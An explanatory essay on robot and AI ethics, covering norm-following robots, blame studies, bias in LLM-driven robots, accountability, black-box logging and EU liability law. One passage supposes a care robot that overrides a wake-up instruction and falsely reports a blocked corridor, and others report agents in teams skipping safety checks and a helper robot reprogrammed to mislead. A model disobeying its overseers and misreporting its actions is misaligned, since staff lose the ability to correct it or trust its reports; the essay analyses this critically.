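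Another commentary, *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), argues that computing capacity alone does not determine which kind of moral reasoning people use. This objection to the theory as an account of human psychology matters less for machines, because designers can still build a machine that chooses its method of moral reasoning based on computing capacity alone.

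Gabriel and Franklin, who also worked on the paper that tested the language models, suggest modifying resource-rational contractualism for AI so that it centres on impartial deliberation instead of bargaining (*Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*). Their version would give the resident's pain more weight than her bargaining power would, but someone would have to specify what impartial people would say. Levine, Chater and colleagues reply to the commentaries in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, where they use the criticisms to revise the theory and clarify its limits.

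### Values in place of detailed guidance

Companies that develop AI models also have to decide how much to leave to the models' judgement. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that the guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It retired much of the detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

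This does not give models general permission to break rules. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and models are supposed to treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people want. They must also stay within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and remain under human oversight. If the care robot ran on such a model, care and harm minimisation would favour relieving the resident's pain, but the doctor's instruction would normally prevail. The five values do not specify how bad the pain would have to be to override that instruction.

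### Is a robot's sacrifice beyond duty?

If a passenger had jumped onto the track to save the stranger, people would have called it heroic, but few would have blamed a passenger who stayed on the platform. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning that they are optional and deserve praise, and that nobody deserves blame for not doing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on supererogation notes that these acts raise deep problems about the nature of duty and its limits.

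One reason to limit duty is that helping can require too great a sacrifice from a person. Scheutz and Arnold point out that if a road worker died saving a child from a car, people might find it noble but regrettable, because the worker's family relied on them. A robot feels no pain, has no life to lose and usually has no one who depends on it in that way. An act that would be heroic for a person may therefore simply be the best action for a robot, and Scheutz and Arnold ask why it shouldn't use every means it has to help.

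They want designers to focus on what the robot does, such as whether it keeps the child safe, rather than on whether it is brave or decent. They also consider that bystanders might defer too much to a robot whose feats impress them, or might copy it. For example, the robot on the track may have to stop other passengers from following it down.

A critic could reply that machine supererogation is a confused idea, because only an agent that has duties and is free to do no more than they require can go beyond them. A robot that jumps off the platform because its program ranks human lives above hardware has not chosen to do more than it must, and staying would not have been a choice either. On this view, we should not assume that moral concepts developed for people will fit machines without substantial revision.

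The critic is right that praising the robot for heroism makes little sense. But designers still have to decide whether it should jump, and they can do that without knowing whether the jump would be supererogatory. Scheutz and Arnold's focus on actions is more useful for that decision.

When a robot sacrifices itself to rescue someone, the loss to its user can be easy to overlook. The robot has nothing to lose, but its user may have no other way of getting home safely and no money for a replacement. The user makes a sacrifice without having chosen it. That is reasonable to save a life, especially if someone compensates the user, but it would be too much to save a stranger's dropped phone. The limits of duty therefore still matter, because the robot is giving up something that belongs to someone else.

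The question is easier when the person who bears the loss is also the one who benefits. In another of Scheutz and Arnold's cases, a robot's owner has insomnia and severe depression and asks it to sit by the bed all night, because they are afraid of doing "something stupid". The robot would miss its overnight charge, which would damage its battery. But the owner's safety matters far more than the battery, and the owner has asked the robot to stay.

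### Whom people blame for standing by

People blame robots for failing to act, whether or not robots can have duties. In the 2015 experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues that Kuipers cites, a human or robot could save four people by killing one. Participants blamed the human more for acting than for doing nothing, but the robot more for doing nothing.

In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found evidence of this difference in three more studies. The robot's appearance also mattered. In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions*, some participants saw pictures of the agent that had to decide whether to redirect a runaway train. They blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for leaving the train on its course than for redirecting it, but the reverse was true for a humanoid robot and for a human.

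The result seems to hold in more than one country. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) compared participants in the United States and Japan. The two groups applied somewhat different norms to robots, but both placed more blame on robots that failed to intervene.

In three studies of a dilemma about national security, Scheutz and colleagues found that people applied the same norms to humans and artificial agents but blamed them differently. The best explanation for the results was that people accept different justifications from each. For instance, they may understand why a person could not bring themselves to kill someone, but not accept that excuse for a machine.

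Sundvall and colleagues note that people expect more utilitarian decisions from robots specifically when the alternative is to do nothing, so the experiments above don't show that people want robots to maximise welfare in general. In eight experiments with 3,752 participants, they removed the option of doing nothing by using a dilemma in which the agent had to choose whom to rescue. People's judgments of the robot's decision then depended on whether a victim was innocent, and not only on the number of lives saved.

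The findings give some support for a companion robot jumping onto the track. If people blame a robot for refusing to kill one person to save four, they would probably also blame one that let a stranger die to protect its own hardware. The findings offer less guidance about the painkiller, because the care robot can do something for the resident without breaking the rule. The participants were also judging stories about strangers, and the relatives of someone a robot had sacrificed might judge it very differently.

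## What if the norms themselves are bad?

A robot that does what people expect can still do wrong, because the expectations may be unfair or mistaken. Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, object that researchers often treat norms as a guide to good behaviour. People often follow norms they don't approve of.

Coggins and Steinert's seven troubles are bias towards one group's norms, paternalism, tyranny of the majority, pluralistic ignorance, paths of least resistance, outdated norms, and norm change caused by robots. They stem from three kinds of failure. A robot may misread what a community wants, follow an unjust norm it has read correctly, or change a norm by following it.

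### When the robot misreads the norm

Suppose a company in western Europe asks its staff which norms a robot receptionist should follow. They say visitors should uncover their faces indoors, so the robot politely asks everyone to do so, and some Muslim women reasonably take offence. The robot has applied one group's norm to everybody. The people it meets may notice such bias before its designers do. In *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a participant in a community discussion asked why robots are always white and whether their design follows Western norms.

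A robot may also follow a norm that people have dropped. When COVID-19 arrived, many Europeans stopped shaking hands within weeks, but a robot trained on earlier greetings would have kept offering its hand. Frequent updates help, but the first people to abandon a norm look just like people breaking it. Twenty years ago, for example, an office worker in a T-shirt would have seemed to be ignoring the dress code. A robot that adapts to every such case will drop norms that people still hold, but if it waits, it will keep following outdated ones.

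Pluralistic ignorance is harder to detect. It occurs when most members of a group privately reject a norm but follow it because they believe the others support it. Coggins and Steinert cite Bicchieri's finding that some parents hit their children mainly because they fear that other parents would otherwise think them weak or uncaring, although most of the other parents also disagree with hitting. A childcare robot that learned from these parents' behavior would infer that they approve of hitting children.

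Misjudgements like this can be very widespread. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) discusses a survey of 125 countries in which 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to help address climate change, but people thought only 43% were.

### When the robot follows an unjust norm

If users vote on a robot's norms and 51% choose one, the other 49% will consider the robot's behavior inappropriate. Requiring a larger majority would leave fewer people dissatisfied, but it would also protect popular norms that ought to change. White Americans generally supported racial segregation for much of the country's history. A robot usher programmed by popular vote in those years might have correctly followed the majority's wishes by sending Black visitors to separate seats.

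People can also keep following a norm they have rejected, because habit is easier than change. Coggins and Steinert call this a path of least resistance. In their example, a company's staff believe in equal treatment but still listen more readily to men, and they recommend a masculine voice for robots that give orders and a feminine one for robots that do communal work. *Gender and Robots* (2022) describes a study whose participants preferred a healthcare robot that presented as female. The review advises roboticists not to exploit such preferences, even when this would help people work better with the robot. A designer who measures only how comfortable users feel would exploit those preferences.

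Paternalism is a problem with how a robot uses a norm. Many people frown on swearing, but a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word forces its user to follow a norm they are entitled to break. Similarly, a hospital robot might order a patient to lose weight. Coggins and Steinert appeal to John Stuart Mill's principle that people may live as they choose as long as they don't harm others. Altruistic machines are especially prone to paternalism because their designers build them to do people good.

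### Evidence of discrimination

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tests two language models on decisions a robot might face. In one set of tests, the model chose between two people, each described by a single trait, such as a man and a woman, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave each person.

GPT-3.5 favoured asking the woman to do the laundry by 42 percentage points and the man to carry a heavy box by 32. Contrary to the stereotype, it favoured the man for serving coffee by 14 points. On average, it favoured asking a non-disabled person to cook dinner over a disabled one by 67 points, even though many of the disabilities would not affect cooking. It also predicted a dirty office when the prompt called the occupant a "gypsy", a word many Romani people consider a slur, but not when the prompt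 called them Romani.

For rescue, by contrast, GPT-3.5 gave low priority to people described as white or able-bodied, among others. Azeem and colleagues consider this mostly positive, because disasters tend to hit excluded groups harder. But the prompt contained no information about anyone's injuries, so the model was using identity as a substitute for need, which a rescue robot should not do, whichever groups benefit.

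In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues had a simulated robot deliver confidential paperwork about maternity, holiday or sick leave. The robot could take it to either Tom, a 25-year-old Asian man, or Mary, a 55-year-old American woman, whose offices were equally far away. With each of the OpenAI models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1), the robot consistently chose Mary, which would leave her with most of the work.

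The experiment can't show whether the models were responding to Mary's age, gender or origin, and they may have assumed she had more experience. When the researchers randomly altered these details before the model saw them, the model divided the work more evenly. This is a good remedy when personal details are irrelevant to the task, but a care robot may need to know that a resident is 90 or uses a wheelchair. Both studies show that the problem can occur, but they used models that are now old, so they don't show how common it is today.

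### How copying a norm can strengthen it

Suppose 100 people live in an apartment block where the norm is not to offer help to a neighbour with heavy bags, because offering seems intrusive. In private, 70 of them oppose it, but 60 of those 70 follow it anyway and only 10 offer help. A robot that learns from public behaviour sees 90% of people following the norm and concludes that it is very popular.

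The owners then bring in 25 robots. Suppose residents judge the norm's popularity by how many of those around them follow it, including the robots. Five of the ten helpers will stop helping if more than 91% follow the norm, and 40 of the silent opponents will start helping if fewer than 75% do.

| Situation | Following the norm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the robots arrive | 90 of 100 | 90% |
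| The robots copy the majority | 115 of 125 | 92% |
| Five helpers then give up | 120 of 125 | 96% |
| The robots offer help instead | 90 of 125 | 72% |
| Forty silent opponents then join in | 50 of 125 | 40% |

If the robots copy the majority, the norm gets stronger even though 70% of residents still oppose it. When the robots next update, they will see 95 of the 100 residents following the norm, up from 90, even if they ignore one another. Coggins and Steinert predict this kind of effect but cite no experiment that measures it in robots. The effect would be weaker if people paid little attention to what robots do.

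Groups of AI agents can get stuck in the same way. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) put 20 agents in a group discussion of a norm or policy, such as a return to the office five days a week. The prompts gave 16 agents private reasons to oppose it and gave the other 4 agents reasons to support it. Across 100 scenarios and eight models, between 64% and 94% of the opponents made supportive or neutral statements in public.

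An extra participant then admitted serious concerns and asked whether anyone else had them. For seven of the eight models, open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed such a rise in 6% of scenarios and Kimi-K2.7 in none. The agents' "private views" came from their prompts, which also gave the opponents a desire to fit in. Without that instruction and the hint that others supported the policy, conformity was still between 52% and 92%. A designer who used such agents to predict how a town would react to a dissenting robot would probably underestimate how quickly people can change.

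### How machines create and delay norms

A robot can also change norms just by doing a job that people used to do. Coggins and Steinert imagine a robot that speaks kindly to patients and respects their privacy, as a nurse would, but can't give medicine or handle an emergency. Patients have to learn not to ask it for painkillers, and nurses have to learn not to leave patients alone with it for long. People may also come to accept a machine's attention as care, which would weaken the norm that care should come from someone who cares, even though the robot follows every norm it was given.

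Assistants that adapt to one person can slow down changes that would otherwise happen. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a user whose values gradually adapt to a changing society, and an assistant that pulls the user back towards its stored picture of those values. If society changes at a steady rate, the user ends up this many steps behind:

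lag = (α + λ) / (λ × w)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the user, and w is how quickly the user adapts to society. With the researchers' default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind society, twice the 20-step lag without the assistant's pull. If the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 24 steps.

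The model treats keeping up with society as beneficial, which is reasonable for a change like giving up handshakes in a pandemic. But if a society is becoming more prejudiced, a lag in adapting could protect people. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. Their results also come from simulations and derivations, with no data from real users.

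Groups of AI agents can develop norms that no designer chose. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired up 24 agents and rewarded each pair for choosing the same letter. The agents didn't know they belonged to a group, but the whole group settled on one letter. When there were only two letters, individual agents had no significant initial preference, yet groups settled on one letter much more often than the other. Agents that always used the letter a group hadn't settled on could convert everyone else if they made up a large enough share of the group, which ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the letter.

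Critics suggested the models might be reproducing well-known experiments from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that models repeating what they had memorised would not have changed their behaviour when committed agents joined.

Letters are harmless, but *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found similar effects with socially loaded words. Single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", while groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Testing one robot for bias may therefore reveal little about a fleet. But these agents were only trying to match each other's words, so the results don't show that a fleet would treat people differently.

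### Testing the remedies

Coggins and Steinert recommend that designers study political theory and social science, build robots that update their norms, and involve users in the design, including people from marginalised groups. The table shows how well the last two remedies address each problem.

| Trouble | Updating the norms | Involving a wide range of people |
|---|---|---|
| Bias towards one group | Fails if the new data leave out the same people | Helps if those people take part |
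| Paternalism | Fails, because the robot may enforce new norms too | Helps only if people can refuse a norm for themselves |
| Tyranny of the majority | Fails, because the robot follows the new majority | Gives minorities a hearing, but others can outvote them |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Fails if the robot watches only public behaviour | Helps if people can answer privately |
| Paths of least resistance | Fails until people change their habits | Helps if people compare their habits with their values |
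| Outdated norms | Helps, but the robot may react too early or too late | Helps if designers ask again regularly |
| Norm change caused by robots | May make it worse, because the robot learns from behaviour it has influenced | Can show which changes people dislike |

Updating therefore solves only one of the seven troubles, and only partly. Involving people helps with more of them, depending on the method. Coggins and Steinert suggest using focus groups to ask whether people truly endorse a norm, but someone who hides their opinion from the neighbours may also hide it in a focus group with those neighbours. In the apartment block, an anonymous poll would reveal the 70% at once, and the residents could then discuss the result.

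Language models might help to find such gaps without a full survey. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best model that Powdthavee and Geiger tested, estimated what people in each country believed about others' willingness to pay, and was off by about 5 percentage points on average. But it did best when the researchers told it how many people were actually willing to pay, and that number still had to come from a survey.

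Neither remedy stops a majority from choosing a norm that harms other people. To prevent that, designers need limits that a vote can't remove. Political theory can help in setting those limits, and Coggins and Steinert recommend John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*.

### What defenders of norms can reply

One reply is that communities also have norms for criticising norms. The company whose staff listen more readily to men also has a norm of equal treatment, and a robot that had learned both could point out the conflict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes AI agents that also formed norms about norms, or "metanorms", just by talking to one another. But metanorms can also protect a bad norm, for example if people punish anyone who lets a violation of it pass. The reply works best where people are free to object, and they often aren't where the norms are worst.

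Defenders can also accept that rights limit what norms may require. A robot usher could follow local manners in most things but refuse to seat people by race, however many residents wanted it to. Anti-discrimination law already sets some of these limits, and Azeem and colleagues note that American federal agencies recognise no exception for AI. Limits based on rights are a convincing answer to tyranny of the majority and to serious cases of paternalism. They wouldn't resolve the apartment block case, because nobody there has a right to help with their bags.

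The last reply is that utility functions carry their designers' biases too, as with the weight the robot by the hole gives its own safety. This is true, but a utility function can at least exclude some biases explicitly. For example, Heitzig and Potham's anonymity condition prevents their robot from giving someone's power less weight because of who they are. But the robot still needs a model of what each person can do. If that model wrongly represents a disabled person as unable to cook, the robot will underestimate what they would gain from an accessible kitchen.

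## Who answers when the help does harm?

Suppose a town wants its robots to follow the norm "shout a warning, and step in if the person doesn't stop". A robot carrying its user's shopping detects a woman heading for a hole in the pavement. It shouts, but she is wearing headphones and keeps walking, so it drives into her path. She falls over it and breaks her wrist. She had already seen the hole and was about to step around it. The robot followed the norm but left her worse off than if it had done nothing.

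The woman needs to know why the robot ran into her, who will pay for her treatment and where she can complain. An investigator needs more detail, such as where the robot predicted she would go and which other actions it considered. Other pedestrians need to know whether the next robot they meet will run into them too. They all depend on accountability, which means someone must explain the robot's conduct to the people it affects and bear consequences for it.

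### Could the robot itself be responsible?

*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) argues that a robot that reliably follows moral norms is a morally responsible agent. It starts from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that an agent is responsible if it is a fitting target of blame, praise and resentment. People base these reactions on behaviour, because they cannot observe one another's motives. Someone who helps a stranger only to impress bystanders usually gets the same praise as someone who cares.

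Blame also influences behaviour. Suppose a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch a match. His friend's resentment gives him a reason to keep his word next time, but it is not what made breaking the promise wrong. Gogoshin concludes that our practices of blame and praise require only the capacity to reliably conform to norms. A robot with that capacity meets the same standard as most people.

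One objection is that a robot only does what its program makes it do. Gogoshin replies that upbringing programs people too, and that someone who is incapable of cruelty still deserves praise for acting well. But Gogoshin concedes that a robot can't feel guilt, and that people who blame it may face a "blame vacuum". As a remedy, Gogoshin proposes "alternative accountability structures", meaning institutions that make amends on behalf of those who can't.

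This concession covers most of what the woman with the broken wrist needs. People would have to run and fund such an institution, so she would still be relying on people to answer for the robot. The argument also helps least in a case like hers, because the robot counts as responsible on the grounds that it follows norms reliably, and it followed this one. If the norm was bad, the people to question are those who chose it.

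The computer scientist Joanna Bryson takes the opposite view. She argues that societies decide whether to count machines as moral agents, and that they should decide not to. Responsibility then stays with the robot's owner or operator, or with its manufacturer if it malfunctions. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) describe robots as tools and also hold that humans are always responsible for making them behave well.

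Bryson's view serves the woman better, because it leads her to people who can compensate her and change the robot. But it can lead to the wrong person being blamed. The owner who sent the robot shopping didn't choose its norms and couldn't have prevented the collision. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for accidents they could not entirely control. A care worker on a night shift could easily be blamed in this way if a robot gave a resident the wrong medicine.

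### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think there may be nobody to blame when a robot does harm, because it makes some decisions that its makers didn't specify and its owner didn't direct. This seems to leave a "responsibility gap", which looks wider if the robot learned its norms from the people of a town. Its makers can say they never wrote the norms, and the townspeople can say they didn't know they were teaching them.

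Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, treat the responsibility gap as a practical problem that regulation or convention can solve. The law can hold a dog's owner responsible for what the dog does, although no owner has full control over a dog. For self-driving cars, they cite a proposal to make all users pay a tax or buy insurance that covers the risks to others.

Suppose 10,000 delivery robots injure five people a year, at an average cost of €40,000 per person. An annual levy of €20 per robot would pay for everyone's compensation, and the woman wouldn't have to prove that anybody was at fault. But a flat levy gives manufacturers no reason to prevent injuries. A levy that charged more for robots with worse safety records would work better, but it would require reliable data on accidents.

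Insurance also leaves what the philosopher John Danaher calls a "retribution gap", because some people want to see an individual punished. Gogoshin dismisses this worry, arguing that the urge to retaliate is morally suspect. That is reasonable when everyone involved took proper care, but a company that knew its robots were knocking people over should not be able to settle the matter by paying its premiums.

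Responsibility is often hard to assign because too many people each bear a small part of it. The designers assumed that pedestrians walk in straight lines, the town wanted robots to step in, and a contractor left the hole open. Formosa and Ryan borrow the term "responsibility networks" for such arrangements. To divide the responsibility fairly, somebody has to find out what happened.

### What a black box can record

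In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Marina Jirotka propose that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard. The black box stores time-stamped records of what the robot sensed, did and decided. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

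The draft requires the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot, so the woman would have someone to call. But including the robot's decisions and the reasons for them is optional.

The draft suggests recording movements and nearby obstacles every two seconds by default, and camera images every ten. A rescue robot would need a more detailed log. In the rescue trials, the robot could change its decision every half second, so a log with one entry every two seconds would capture only one decision in four. It could miss the turning back and forth that caused the robot to save neither proxy human.

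The log should also include the scores of the actions the robot rejected, because the chosen action alone doesn't explain the choice. This would take little storage. With 30 possible actions and two danger scores for each, the robot would record 120 numbers a second.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that a record of the robot's ethical reasoning just before an accident would let an investigator find out exactly why it made a wrong decision. This is realistic if the robot follows written rules. In the woman's case, the log might show that the robot predicted she would walk straight on, scored the danger to her as 10 if it stood still and 4 if it collided with her, and chose the action with the lower score. The investigator could see that the prediction was wrong and that the robot then applied its rule correctly.

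The claim is too optimistic for learned ethics. If the robot had consulted a model like Delphi, the log would contain a description of the scene and a verdict such as "you should stop her". Investigators could run the model again with small changes, for example by adding that the woman had looked at the hole, to learn which details affect the verdict, but they still wouldn't know why. If the robot keeps learning, they would also need a copy of the model from the time of the accident, since the current version might give a different verdict.

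Some learned systems are easier to investigate than others. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner stores norms as explicit rules, along with its confidence in each, so an investigator could see from a log that a robot ignored a duty because it was only 40% sure the duty existed. A language model can write down reasons for a decision, but those reasons may not be what produced it.

### Transparency for different people

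An investigator can use a log of danger scores, but the woman probably can't. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard that sets separate requirements for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The engineering organisation IEEE has since published the standard as IEEE 7001-2021. It covers care robots and software such as chatbots, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

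Each group has a transparency scale from 0 (none) to 5. The table shows the draft's levels for two of the groups, as they apply to robots.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the situation around the robot |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
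| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so we learn very little from a company's statement that its robot complies. The company should also give the level for each group. Winfield and colleagues consider level 3 enough for investigators of an imaginary hospital cleaning robot, because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. By the same reasoning, a robot that weighs one person's safety against another's should reach at least level 4.

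The levels for users would help people before an accident as well as after. A care-home resident could ask what the robot would do if she refused her medicine, and object before the robot did it. But explanations can also mislead, and Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which they made people too confident in a model.

The woman in the street was not a user, so these levels don't cover her. The draft's lowest level for the public requires robots to identify themselves as machines, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data the robots collect. That information matters because a detailed log also records people who never agreed to it. The woman's claim might depend on images from a camera that also filmed everyone else on the pavement.

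### Investigating an accident

A black box is of little use unless someone has the skill and authority to examine it. In their paper on accident investigation, Winfield and colleagues imagine Rose, an elderly woman who falls while reaching for a high cupboard. Her care robot is supposed to call for help but doesn't, and a neighbour finds her on the floor.

The investigators interview Rose and the people who saw her that day, and extract the data from the black box. The data include no record of the fall, but they show that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the devices in her home, and that it had asked aloud for help with this. Rose probably didn't understand the problem. A cleaner had also wiped the robot with disinfectant, as the retirement complex required, and this had almost certainly damaged its sensors.

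The investigators then use why-because analysis, in which they test whether one event caused another by asking whether the second would have happened without the first. Rose had forgotten to wear her alarm bracelet, for example, but the bracelet relied on the same hub and would have failed anyway. They conclude that the robot didn't cause the fall but did fail to raise the alarm. They recommend a backup connection through the mobile phone network, and alerts that go to an engineer instead of Rose.

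The same test applies to the broken wrist. The robot would not have intervened if it had predicted that the woman would step around the hole, so the straight-line prediction was a cause. The collision score of 4 was not a cause, because a robot that puts the person first intervenes whenever a collision scores below 10. Designers who raised the score to 9 would not have prevented the accident.

Investigations like this aim to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In aviation, investigators' findings from major accidents may be barred from use in punishing individuals or pursuing legal claims, so that witnesses feel free to talk. This is good for safety, but the woman needs evidence for her claim. A reasonable compromise would be to give both sides the robot's log and keep the interviews confidential.

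In 2020, Winfield and colleagues knew of no organization that investigated accidents with social robots, their term for robots that work among people. They suggested a team of three independent experts, a senior manager from the place where the accident happened and an engineer from the manufacturer. The manager and the engineer know the most about the setting and the machine, but their employers may be at fault, and nobody on the team represents the injured person.

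They also want a record of every accident and near miss. American regulators received 10,624 reports about robotic surgery between 2000 and 2013, which covered 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths in more than 1.75 million procedures. By contrast, the researchers learned only from newspapers that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall.

### Choices that nobody notices

Investigators can look into a failure only if someone notices it, and a robot's reports could hide it. Suppose a care home tells its robot to wake a resident at six every morning, and the model behind the robot treats this as unkind. The robot might arrive late each day and falsely report that the corridor was blocked. Waking her later might even be better for her, but the staff couldn't discuss a decision they didn't know about. The black box would contain this false reason, and investigators could detect it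 only by comparing it with the camera images or by testing the robot on similar tasks that raised no ethical doubts.

Responsibility can also get lost when machines work in teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that a model that behaved safely on its own did not necessarily do so in a team of its copies. One cause appears to be diffusion of responsibility, which also affects human bystanders. Agents in teams made fewer checks and were more likely to ignore problems or pass them on.

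Naming one agent as the safety lead helped, as did giving the team a shared safety specification. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. The researchers tested only Claude models, so other models may behave differently. Still, a care home with several robots would be wise to decide in advance which one responds when a resident falls. It should also name an accountable member of staff, because a robot can't compensate anyone if it fails.

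### What the law provides

In the European Union, the woman's best route to compensation is probably the revised Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. Manufacturers must compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless and the injured person didn't buy the product. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, so a manufacturer can't avoid liability just by saying that the robot taught itself.

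The woman would still have to show that the robot was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. This could be difficult because the robot worked as intended. The case might depend on whether people are entitled to expect a robot not to step in front of them, which is close to asking what the social norm is.

The directive does make evidence easier to get. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's log. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the robot was defective.

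The AI Act regulates AI systems but doesn't compensate people they injure. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The Act requires high-risk systems, including those that prioritise emergency patients, to keep automatic logs and allow human oversight. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as machinery. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

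The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has stricter rules for machines whose behaviour evolves through learning. These machines must record data on their safety-related decisions, and manufacturers must keep the data for a year. But these records are meant to show the authorities that the machine complies with the regulation, not to help injured people.

The regulation also bars such machines from acting beyond their defined task and movement space. A companion robot that learns could therefore break the rules by jumping onto a subway track to save a stranger, unless its makers had included rescue in its task. Makers of altruistic machines will have to decide in advance what kinds of help to allow.

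Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or that someone else shares the fault, so the law doesn't guarantee compensation. But a company can't use Gogoshin's argument to shift legal responsibility onto its robot.

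### Should anyone build such machines?

Some critics would avoid these problems by not building moral machines. Formosa and Ryan respond to Wynsberghe and Robbins, who argue that designers should make machines safe instead of giving them moral judgement. Robbins later suggests "enveloping" AI, or restricting it to a controlled setting. A dishwasher, for example, can't hit anyone the way a humanoid robot at a sink might, because it cleans dishes inside a box.

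Formosa and Ryan reply that safety is sometimes not enough. A safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it won't rescue someone who falls in either. A robot may also have to choose whom to help first, or balance a patient's safety against their right to refuse medicine. When there is no time to ask a person, the machine needs some way to make the moral decision itself. They don't think every machine needs this ability. A toaster, for example, does not.

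Vanderelst and Winfield warn that a machine that can help people can also be turned against them. In their experiment, one small humanoid robot played a game of choosing between two buttons, and a second robot helped it. When the player headed for the wrong button, the helper pointed to the correct one. Changing a single line of code made the helper take the reward for itself, and another change to the same line made it direct the player to the wrong button.

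The experiment shows that the ability to predict what someone will do can be used for harm as well as good. It doesn't show how easily such a robot could deceive a person, because the player's program always made it follow the helper's advice. Robots could check their ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed, but Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that this would stop determined designers or hackers. They conclude that preventing misuse requires legislation.

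The risk of misuse is a good reason to control who can modify these machines, but a weaker reason not to build them. Even a delivery robot that only avoids pedestrians has to predict where they will walk, so banning altruistic robots would not remove the ability that makes misuse possible.

Accountability is a more serious obstacle. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, a Swedish survey by Nääs, Thellman and Ziemke (2025), one participant said that "individuals" who can't be held accountable should not make moral decisions. A robot can't be held accountable on its own, but a manufacturer or care home could be held accountable for it. Winfield, who built the rescue robot, considers the ethics of the people who make and use robots much more urgent than ethics for the robots themselves.

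An ordinary precaution is usually the better choice where it would work. A barrier around the hole would protect pedestrians for less money than a robot, and without the risk of a broken wrist. But nobody can put a barrier around every danger, and a person who has fallen onto a subway track needs help immediately. Formosa and Ryan's argument is convincing for such emergencies, as long as the manufacturer has insurance and a named person has to answer for what the robot does. It is less convincing for the early painkiller, because there is time to find a doctor.

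## Who should choose the norms?

Even if the woman with the broken wrist gets compensation and an explanation, she may object to the norm itself. Her town decided that robots should step in front of people who don't stop. Elsewhere, a manufacturer, a panel of experts or the pedestrians might have made that decision.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) call a policy legitimate when the people subject to it have good reason to support it. People can have such a reason even if they would have preferred a different norm, just as someone who loses a fair vote usually accepts the result.

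### Four candidates

Companies choose most of the norms at present because they build the machines. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, for example, is the final authority on how the company intends its model Claude to behave. A company knows what its machine can do, and it can correct a bad norm quickly. If it publishes the norms in plain language, outsiders can also argue with them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) counts this as an advantage of written principles over the opaque choices of paid raters. But a company has money at stake. A robot's manufacturer might prefer a norm of never touching anyone, because a pedestrian the robot knocks over is more likely to sue than one it fails to save.

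Experts can foresee consequences that other people miss and give reasons that others can check. An emergency doctor, for example, knows which injuries can't wait. But this knowledge doesn't settle whose interests should come first, and experts can misjudge what people care about. Lee and colleagues give the example of software for setting school start times in Boston. Its designers tried to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things that mattered to the community. People objected, and the city never adopted the software.

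The people affected by a machine have to live with its norms, and they know their own needs best. But those who attend a consultation may differ from the rest, and may choose norms that disadvantage the rest.

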